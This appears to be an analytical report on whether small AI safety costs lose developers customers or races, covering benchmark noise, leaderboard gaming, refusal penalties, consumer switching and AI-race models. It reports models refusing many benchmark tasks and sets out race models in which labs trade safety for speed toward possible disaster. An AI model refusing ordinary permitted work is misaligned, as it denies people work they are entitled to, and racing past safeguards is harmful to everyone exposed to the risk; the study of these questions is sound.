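| Quality | Keeps the request | Loses it |
| Balanced | Loses it | Loses it |
| Cost | Loses it | Keeps it |

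Few people would change suppliers to save 3%, but a router can do so on the next request. Customers can limit the router to models they have approved, so that it uses a new model only if they add it. InfoQ (2026) expects that most teams won't have changed this setting.

Companies that run their own tests often set minimums and then rank the models that pass. Verint did this when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku, using a first round of checks for the minimums and a set of test questions for the ranking.

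Public tenders commonly work in a similar way, with compulsory requirements followed by points for price and quality. Suppose price is worth 30 points out of 100, and each bid scores 30 × the lowest price ÷ its own price. If the company with the safeguard bids $10.30 a batch and its rival bids $10, the company gets 29.13 points for price and the rival gets 30. If the tender also gives up to 10 points for safety, the company can make up the 0.87-point difference with a safety rating 8.7 percentage points higher than its rival's. If safety earns no points and the bids are otherwise equal, the company loses the whole contract because its price is 30 cents a batch higher.

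Public leaderboards seem to matter more for shortlisting models than for the final choice. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) studied eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboards but still used them to narrow their options. Their colleagues had more influence on which model they picked. A study of eight researchers can't show how companies choose, but for a buyer who tests the top five models, the gap between fifth and sixth place matters much more than the gap between first and second.

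### How much of a small gap is luck

A test uses a sample of the questions it could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, for questions that are either right or wrong:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

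If a second model scores 78% on a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = 2.6 points

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors. A gap has to be about 5 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, so a 2-point safety cost would be lost in the noise.

Testing both models on the same questions helps, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. The formula becomes

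√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the models' results. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

The standard error falls much further when a developer compares a model with a safer version of itself, because the two usually give the same answers. Suppose they get the same result on 480 of the 500 questions, the original alone gets 15 right, and the safer version alone gets 5 right. The safer version then scores 2 percentage points lower, a difference of 10 questions, with a standard error of only 0.9 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the loss is real. A customer who sees only the two averages can't do this calculation, so a developer may worry about a loss that its customers have no good way to detect.

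Asking each question several times also reduces the noise. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, or 1 to 2 points after averaging over repeated answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 1.8 points would then be 3 to 4.5 points.

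When buyers pick the top-scoring model, noise in the test softens the penalty for a small safety cost. With r at 0.5, a model that is really 2 points worse than its rival still scores higher on about 14% of 500-question tests, and a model that is 0.2 points worse scores higher on about 46%. If 1,000 buyers each wrote their own test, the model that is 0.2 points worse would win about 460 of them, but if they all followed the same leaderboard, it would win all of them or none. A shared ranking therefore makes a tiny safety cost much riskier for the developer, although it hardly changes the average number of buyers won.

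The top-ranked model on a benchmark usually owes its position to luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models in their snapshot shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers drew 5,000 random samples of the tasks and ranked the models on each. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model came first in 26%. They estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high and that 13 models belonged in the leading group.

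The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. A safety measure that lowered a model's score by 2 points, more than twice the median rise, would often keep that model from setting a record, even though many of the records were partly luck. Xu and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere, with several models in the leading group on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied.

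### Close rankings in 2026

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by votes instead of correct answers. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The difference between two models' scores gives the chance that the higher-ranked one wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

In mid-November 2026, Arena gave the top two models, both from Google, scores of 1526 and 1522. By this formula, the leader would beat the second model 50.6% of the time and the tenth, at 1497, 54% of the time. The leader's score had a margin of error of 10 points, more than twice its lead.

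Anthropic and Meta also swapped third and fourth place over differences just as small. HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 third with a score of 1509 and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth with 1507. By mid-November, a Meta model was third with 1511 and an Anthropic model was fourth with 1507.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the gap between first and tenth place on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Developers tended to catch up where they were weakest. For every 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next models gained an average of 4.8 points more in that category. A safety measure that lowers a model's score by a few points therefore drops it more places than it used to, but the developer may also recover those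 places sooner.

A model may hold first place only briefly. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, Fable 5 took first place on June 9, a week after Claude Opus 4.8 had reached it (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). New competitors also arrive often. Eight models joined Arena's search leaderboard on October 13 alone (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). A company like Verint, which replaces its models about once a year, can't keep up with changes this fast. A developer that loses first place for a week therefore mostly loses the buyers who are choosing a model that week.

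### Whether rank changes what customers and developers do

Raman and colleagues matched Arena scores with usage on OpenRouter and found that models within 150 points of the leader processed 70% of the tokens. Since 196 models were within that range in November, this suggests that customers avoid models that are much worse, but not that they care about the order of the best ones. Usage also became more evenly spread as the rankings got closer. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers, which gives more weight to those with large shares, rose 2.7-fold. If most customers picked the top model, usage would have stayed concentrated.

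OpenAI is another counterexample. Its highest-placed model was only 23rd on Arena's main ranking in mid-November, but its revenue had just grown by almost 50% in three months. Many of its customers probably chose it for its brand, its products or its results on other tests.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of rank itself, because better models both rank higher and attract more customers. Raman and colleagues don't claim a causal effect, and *The Trust Paradox* leaves the influence of leaderboards on actual choices to future work. To help measure the effect of rank, researchers could compare how usage changes after two equally good models get different ranks by chance.

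There is better evidence that developers care about rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena let a few developers do this and publish only the scores they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. That is about 6 points, given a typical margin of error of the same size, and would have been enough to raise the tenth-ranked model in November to the score of the sixth.

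Developers can also train models to win Arena votes. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising Arena's share of a model's training data from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on Arena, but the experiment doesn't depend on their opinion of Arena.

A model's rank can change when other models are added or removed, even if its own answers stay the same. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) calculated that including or excluding one family of models moved other models by up to four places. In a simulation, adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model moved one model from 19th to 4th. A developer that gives up a safety measure to gain two places could lose them when a competitor releases a new model.

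### Whether safety measures lower scores

The effect of a safeguard on a model's score depends heavily on how evaluators treat refusals. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score at Vals AI, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it dropped the model from 2nd place to 94th on the graduate-level science test. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, but Opus 4.8 answered those instead, and Fable 5 still set a record of 53%.

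Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows the same pattern for the next version. When every task that needed an older model's help counted as a failure, the Vals Index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, where older models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%.

Even the software that runs a test can change the result, and the difference could be large enough to decide a ranking by itself. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks in one benchmark when it used a program called Pi, but only 16.8% when it used Anthropic's Claude Code.

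A safeguard can also leave a model without a benchmark score. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to test the model because this policy would have exposed the test's private questions.

Refusals also lower a model's score on leaderboards that use votes. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites a study of about 50,000 Arena votes in which answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for ordinary answers. The study didn't adjust for differences between the prompts, so the refusals may not explain the whole gap. If they did, a model that refused 5% of voters' prompts would lose about 10 Arena points, which would have moved the fourth-ranked model in November to about ninth. At the earlier example's rate of one wrong refusal in 2,000 requests, the loss would be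 about 0.1 points, far too small to notice.

Voters may also prefer a wrong answer to no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, though explaining an occasional refusal made it more acceptable. A safeguard that stops a model from guessing could therefore lower the model's Arena rank while raising its score on a test that penalizes errors.

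### When buyers score safety as well

Some buyers do consider safety, usually as a minimum requirement. Verint's check for bias is one example, and Microsoft's router doesn't send requests to models outside a customer's approved list, even when an approved model fails. In Menlo's 2024 survey, security and safety was the most common reason for changing models, though many of those buyers may have meant the security of their own data.

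A minimum safety requirement can turn a small difference in safety into a large commercial advantage. If a tender requires the 5% safeguard, every bidder without it is disqualified, and the others pay the same 30 cents. If the tender only gives a few points for safety, a bidder can skip the safeguard and still win with a lower price.

Minimum requirements can also work against safety. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over which uses Anthropic would allow, and a lower price or a higher benchmark score wouldn't have met the department's requirement.

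## Why consumers stay with a chatbot

Microsoft's router can move a request to another model over a 1% difference in price. Most chatbot users don't compare models before each question, and most pay nothing, so a 3% price rise doesn't affect them. Safety measures could drive them away only by making answers slightly worse or refusals slightly more common. The best evidence on whether that happens comes from an experiment with search engines and from a few occasions when many chatbot users complained or switched.

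### How people divide their use between chatbots

ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025 (Moon, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* ["OpenAI reaches a billion active users three years and eight months after launch"]). OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*) but did so only in July 2026. By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

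Google's Gemini app passed a billion users in October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, so comparing their totals understates ChatGPT's lead.

Estimates of each chatbot's share vary widely, and they measure different things. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) counts website visits. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counts users across apps and websites, as reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. The marketing firm Graphite counts sessions, or each time someone opens a chatbot, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Pew Research Center asked US adults which chatbots they ever use and published the results in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use,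 across age groups* (2026).

| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits (Similarweb) | June 2025 | 76% | under 9% | 2% |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | May 2026 | 53% | 27–28% | 9% |
| People (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Web and app sessions at six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| US adults who ever use it (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

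ChatGPT's share is much higher in Graphite's figures mainly because people open its phone app so often. According to The Decoder, the average user had over 100 mobile sessions a month with ChatGPT in data up to January 2026, and about 50 with Gemini. The fall in ChatGPT's share of website visits therefore overstates how much use has moved to other chatbots. That fall may also have stopped. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives a Similarweb figure of 56.4% for the autumn, though Similarweb doesn't always compare the same set of sites.

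Website figures also miss a lot of Gemini's use because they leave out its features inside Google Search and Google's office software. In a September report on Anthropic, Similarweb warned that its traffic shares were "not a market-share figure" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*).

Many consumers use more than one chatbot and can move a question to a rival in seconds. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in early 2026 that about 20% of people who used ChatGPT's website in a given week also used Gemini that week. In a survey of chatbot users described in Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), 91% had used ChatGPT regularly at some point and 64% had used Gemini regularly, so at least 55% had used both.

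Figures on who comes back are harder to find. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has by far the highest share of monthly users who open the app on a given day, followed by Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Rijo reports that the share of new users of Claude's website who still use it after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Even at the higher rate, more than half left within six months, so people do drop chatbots, at least before they have settled on one.

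### The search engine experiment

Google has about 90% of the web search market. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this share comes from people preferring Google and how much from people never thinking about the alternative. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 US computer users and used a browser extension to record which search engine each person used for two months. Of these participants, 1,461 stayed to the end.

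They divided the people who used Google into groups:

- One group had to choose a search engine and got help changing the setting. Only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing.
- Another could earn a payment by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose again. Of those who accepted $10, 33% chose to keep Bing.
- A third could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody reminded them to change back. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later.

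Allcott and colleagues estimated that the effort of switching from Google was negligible. If that effort had kept people with Google, many more of the first group would have left once they had help. Most people preferred Google, but many had underestimated Bing because they had never used it. Of the people who chose to keep Bing after two weeks, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

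When people in the third group were asked why they still used Bing, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine. In their model, if everyone paid attention and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, and Google would still have about three quarters of users.

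The experiment also tested a loss of quality. For half of the people who were offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on every Bing page, putting the best link at the bottom. These people rated Bing's results as significantly less relevant, but the share using Bing was only 3.4 percentage points lower than in the other half. That difference could be due to chance, although the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. Google's internal tests, which came out in the US government's antitrust case, similarly suggested that even a significant loss of quality wouldn't cost it much revenue.

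Reversing every page of results is a much bigger change than a model scoring 2 points lower on a test. If consumers treat chatbots as they treat search engines, a developer would lose very few of them over a safety cost of a few percent. But many searches are for something like a bank's website, which is easy to spot anywhere on the page, whereas a mistake in a chatbot's answer can be serious and hard to notice. The participants were also paid survey takers, and they all used computers rather than phones.

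### Habit, reputation, memory and subscriptions

OpenAI says that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of task, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*. This looks like a growing habit, though part of the increase would come from less interested users dropping out if OpenAI counted only people who were still using ChatGPT after six months.

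A habit can also form quickly with a new product, as it did for the people who used Bing for two weeks. If ChatGPT wrongly refuses a question, the user may try Gemini instead and find it better than they expected. A refusal is therefore riskier for a developer than an answer that is 2% worse, because it gives the user a reason to open a rival's product.

Reputation matters most to people who haven't tried the alternatives. In a survey by Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, Claude had the largest gap between its own users' ratings and everyone else's. Only 6% of US adults used Claude in early 2026, so most Americans had no experience that could correct a low opinion of it. In web search, Google users similarly underestimated Bing.

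Chatbots can remember facts about a user and refer to old conversations, which gives users a reason to stay that search engines mostly lack. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a medical condition or a novel in progress would have to explain it all again elsewhere. Economists call this a switching cost, and it has become smaller. A user can ask one chatbot to write down everything it remembers and paste the result into another, and Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for this in 2026. But the summary leaves out most of what was in the conversations.

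There is little direct evidence of how many people stay with a chatbot because of its memory. Memory clearly didn't prevent Gemini and Claude from growing quickly. One reason may be that people can leave their history in ChatGPT and still use another chatbot for new tasks.

Subscribers probably stick more closely to one product, because extra questions there cost them nothing, while a second subscription might cost another $20 a month. ChatGPT had over 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, including business customers, or about one in twelve weekly users. In January, a16z estimated that ChatGPT had eight times as many US subscribers as Claude and four times as many as Gemini. But Claude's subscriber base had more than tripled in a year and Gemini's had grown by 258%, so rivals were still finding people willing to pay despite ChatGPT's head start.

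Few consumers seem willing to pay for protection itself. In Profound's survey, over 80% of users worried about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for better privacy. The share among users in general is probably lower, because 32% of the survey's ChatGPT users had a paid plan, about four times the proportion in OpenAI's own figures.

### Assistants that come with the phone or computer

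Google is replacing Google Assistant on Android phones with Gemini. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* expects much of Gemini's future use on phones to come from people who keep using their phone's assistant as before while the software behind it changes. The pattern is similar in Google Search, where Similarweb found that use of AI Overviews, which appear automatically above ordinary results, kept rising, while use of AI Mode, which people have to choose, levelled off and then began to fall.

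People who use an assistant because it is already there are unlikely to leave over a small loss of quality. In the Bing experiment, many people kept a search engine they liked less because switching back didn't seem worth the trouble. Allcott and colleagues' model implies that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, even though many of those users would strongly prefer Google.

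Yet several AI products with excellent placement have attracted fewer people than ChatGPT, which most users had to seek out:

- Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows and Office, but only 17% of US adults told Pew that they ever use it.
- Meta has put its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and 14% use it.
- Apple's Siri comes with every iPhone. PYMNTS found that this hasn't led to much use of it as a chatbot, although 45% of the people in Inflection AI's survey had used Siri regularly for something.
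- Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing before Google added one to its search engine. By May 2023 this didn't appear to have won Bing any market share, as *Market or Markets?* (2024) notes.

Default placement alone doesn't explain Gemini's growth either. Between June 2025 and May 2026, its US phone app grew more slowly than those of ChatGPT's other main challengers, while its website gained quickly. Placement seems to work best when an assistant takes over something people already do, such as searching Google, and less well when people must learn to use a new button while a chatbot they like is one tap away.

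In January 2026 Apple agreed to base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini models. In deals like this, the company offering the assistant chooses the model, so it judges a small safety cost instead of the assistant's users. Apple can compare prices and test results as carefully as any other large business customer.

### When users protested or moved

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, from the menu. GPT-5 scored better on most tests, but many users found it colder and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

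These users had received a model with better test scores, but for those attached to GPT-4o's manner, OpenAI had replaced the whole product, a far larger change than a few percent. A safety measure, such as making a model less flattering or less willing to act as a companion, could have the same effect without lowering any score.

The protest had no obvious effect on ChatGPT's total use, and its weekly users passed 800 million two months later. Graphite found that ChatGPT sessions stayed roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, but the protest is unlikely to explain a year without growth, because within days OpenAI partly reversed the change that had prompted it.

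Gemini's rise is a better explanation. Visits to its website began to climb steeply around September 2025, when Google was adding more AI to its search engine. a16z also credits better products, particularly Google's creative tools. Gemini's advantage was far larger than a few percent, since Google could offer new abilities to people who already used its other services every day.

Even so, few people seem to have abandoned ChatGPT altogether. Similarweb describes visits to ChatGPT's website as roughly flat. Its share of visits to all chatbots fell from 76% to 53%, which would happen if total visits grew by 43% while its own stayed the same. Its weekly users grew by a quarter between October 2025 and July 2026 while sessions hardly changed, so the average user opened ChatGPT about a fifth less often. Lighter use by newcomers may explain some of that drop, but people taking some of their questions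 to Gemini would have the same effect.

The third case, Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over autonomous weapons and surveillance, is the most closely related to safety. When OpenAI made its own deal with the department in late February 2026, some ChatGPT users publicly cancelled their subscriptions, and Claude went to the top of Apple's US download chart. Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April.

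The dispute can't account for all of this, because Similarweb dates the change to February and the dispute didn't reach a crisis until most of that month had passed. Similarweb doesn't give a cause, but says such a sudden rise usually follows a specific event involving the product or its distribution. Anthropic also released a new model and advertised during the Super Bowl in February.

The dispute over weapons and surveillance was reported around the world, but it moved at most about a tenth of ChatGPT's web traffic. Even if all 621 million extra visits had come from people leaving ChatGPT, they would have equaled about 11% of the 5.84 billion visits that Similarweb recorded for ChatGPT in August 2025. The real loss must have been smaller, because ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat and its weekly users kept growing.

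Claude kept its gains. Monthly visits stayed between 947 and 969 million from May to August, and the share of returning visitors rose to 74%, from 62% a year earlier. Its developer gained consumers by refusing something on ethical grounds, but it did so in a public quarrel with a government, and a filter that nobody hears about wouldn't attract consumers in the same way.

### How small a penalty goes unnoticed

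Consumers would find it hard to notice that safety training had made a chatbot a few percent worse, even if they tried. If the share of good answers fell from 80% to 78%, someone who asked each version a different set of questions would need roughly 3,000 answers from each to distinguish the difference from chance. At 10 questions a day, that would take ten months per version.

Refusals are easier to notice, but they have to be fairly common before they make a person look for an alternative. At the earlier example's rate of one wrong refusal in 2,000 requests, a person who sends 10 messages a day would get one about every 200 days. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in up to 5% of sessions, so someone with 100 sessions a month could have run into them five times a month, which is often enough to make them look elsewhere.

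So most consumers probably wouldn't notice a loss of two or three percent in average quality, or wrong refusals at a rate of one in thousands. They are much more likely to notice a change of personality, a blocked use they care about or a refusal every few days. A small loss of quality may still drive some users away. With over a billion users, a 0.5% fall in their number would be several million people, and neither the search experiment nor the movements between chatbots could reveal a fall that small.

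Price matters only to the minority who pay. Passing on the cost of the 5% safeguard might add 3%, or 60 cents a month, to a $20 subscription. The search experiment gives a rough idea of how subscribers might respond if someone drew their attention to the increase. Paying Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, compared with 1.2% when they had to choose a search engine without a payment. Linear interpolation between these results suggests that 28 cents for two weeks, equivalent to 60 cents a month, would move about 8% more of them. Far fewer subscribers would probably react to a price increase without the clear offer and help with switching that people had in the experiment. Some of those who cancelled would return to the free version of the same chatbot, so the developer would lose their fees but keep them as users.

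Own-price elasticity doesn't apply to the other eleven in twelve users, because they pay nothing and a 3% rise on zero is still zero. A developer can't pass the cost on to them as a higher price unless it starts charging them, which would be a much bigger change. Otherwise, it has to absorb the cost, lower the limit on free messages or show more advertising.

Suppose a free user costs $1.00 a month in compute and brings in $1.20 from advertising. The safeguard adds 5 cents, so it takes a quarter of the 20-cent profit even if nobody leaves. To recover the 5 cents, the developer needs about 4% more advertising. According to Similarweb, about 26% of ChatGPT's answers contain an ad, so OpenAI would have to raise that to about 27%. Few users would likely leave over this. When Allcott and colleagues removed most of the ads from Bing for some participants, they detected no effect on how many people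 used it.

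## Races for first place and the size of the leader's lead

Loyal customers protect a developer's current sales, but they don't help it be the first to build something much more valuable, such as AI that could replace most of its own researchers. If a company's leaders expect the winner of that race to take most of the future market, they may drop a safety measure that slows development, even if keeping it would lose them hardly any customers.

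Suppose a company's present business is worth $100 billion, and its leaders expect another $1 trillion to go to whoever wins the race. A safeguard that permanently drives away 0.5% of customers costs the company about $500 million. If the safeguard also causes a short delay that lowers the company's chance of winning by one percentage point, the expected loss is another $10 billion. That second figure depends on guesses about the size of the prize and how much a short delay matters.

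*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind in building artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) might never catch up.

### When the fastest team always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

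score = c − s

The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore gives up the chase if

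s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.2, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.15. Winning would be worth almost 0.15 to that team, compared with 0.10 if the leader won. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could take every precaution.

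At an enmity of 1, the leader can give up its whole lead for safety but no more, so any safety cost larger than the lead is decisive. With less enmity, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than win carelessly itself.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. That equals the largest possible difference in capability between two teams when μ is 1, but only a tenth of the largest possible difference when μ is 10. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

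| What each team knows | 2 teams, expensive safety (μ = 1) | 5 teams, expensive safety | 2 teams, cheap safety (μ = 10) | 5 teams, cheap safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

The race is much less dangerous when safety precautions set a team back only slightly. But when teams know how they compare and the top two are almost level, the leader neglects even these precautions. Such close races are more common with five teams than with two.

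The model may overstate the danger of a small safety cost, because the slightest difference in score decides the race. It also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes.

### When effort only raises the odds

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a contest in which the better developer is likelier to win but can still lose:

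chance of winning = own performance ÷ total performance of all developers

Suppose two developers each have a performance of 100, and one loses 5% of it to a safety measure. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 48.7% (95 ÷ 195). In Armstrong's contest, the same loss would take its chance from 50% to zero. If the developer had started at 120, its chance would fall from 54.5% to 53.3%, whereas in Armstrong's contest it would still be certain to win. When better performance only raises the chance of winning, a small loss of performance therefore never decides the race, but it lowers even a clear leader's chance.

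In this model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly extra compute helps, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Safety is expressed as odds, so a developer with a safety of 9 has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. In the main version, a disaster caused by any developer ruins the prize for everyone, so two developers who each have a safety of 9 have an 81% chance of avoiding one.

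Jensen and colleagues computed the point at which no developer would want to change its choices. Competition between evenly matched developers led to low safety. According to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a small lead can be worse for safety than an even match, because a developer slightly behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. An overwhelming lead was safest, because rivals could barely compete and the leader had compute to spare.

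Giving one developer cheaper compute can reduce safety unless the discount is very large. Helping a developer that was only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduced safety too, because the rival took more risks to keep up.

In Armstrong's model, by contrast, any increase in the lead makes the winner safer, until it is completely safe. One reason for the difference is that in the main version of Jensen's model, a developer can cause a disaster even if it loses the race. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of inputs but didn't prove them. They also assumed a fixed prize. If a more capable system earned more, even a developer without serious rivals would have a reason to favor performance over safety.

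### When a tiny lead ends the race

A lead can also end a race early by making the other side give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms trying to make the same discovery. Research costs each firm the same amount per month, and a firm with more experience is more likely to succeed in the next month. One firm working alone would expect a profit, but both would expect a loss if they both kept going from the start.

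Suppose one of two firms starts its research slightly earlier. If both continue, it will always be the first to gain enough experience to break even against an active rival. From then on it will stay, and the follower, which still expects a loss, will have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at once instead of paying for research it will later abandon. This can happen even if the lead is only a day and the follower was almost as likely to make the discovery.

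The 5% safeguard delays research by about seven days if the company takes the chips from research. In a race like this one, that delay would make a firm with a five-day lead lose, but not one with a ten-day lead. Once its rival had quit, the leader could take precautions that slowed its research much more without losing the race.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. Overtaking is possible if research has several stages and the follower gets lucky in an early one, or if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that in such races firms compete hard while they are close, and followers quit only when they fall far behind.

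AI developers often overtake each other, and they test new models privately before releasing them. A developer in second place can also earn billions of dollars from its existing models, so it doesn't have to win the race to pay for its research. A rival's lead of a few days is therefore unlikely to make a major developer give up.

### Why companies race despite a shared danger

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on average.

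In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why firms race despite the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Suppose a successful AGI is worth $50 billion to the winner, a catastrophe would cost each of two firms $100 billion, and whichever system comes first has a 40% chance of causing one. If one firm races, the other expects to lose $40 billion by staying out. If the second firm also races and has a 50% chance of being first, it expects the same loss but also a gain of $15 billion (50% × 60% × $50 billion). Both firms therefore race and expect to lose $25 billion each, although neither would lose anything if both stayed out.

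Making the catastrophe ten times as expensive doesn't change the decision, because racing is still $15 billion better than staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that companies may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. But this assumes that a firm can't reduce the danger by staying out. If staying out lowered the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 39%, a firm that stood to lose $2 trillion would avoid $20 billion in expected losses, which is more than the $15 billion it expects to gain from racing.

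The number of firms also affects whether extra resources help. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the danger when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A subsidy to help developers pay for safeguards could therefore fail in a crowded race if it left them with more money for speed. Restricting the subsidy to safeguards might work better, though developers could still move their own money from safety to speed.

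### Whether rivals can slow down together

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, and a firm's maximum speed of AI development is 1. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits, and it is possible only when the best AI system is ahead of safety research.

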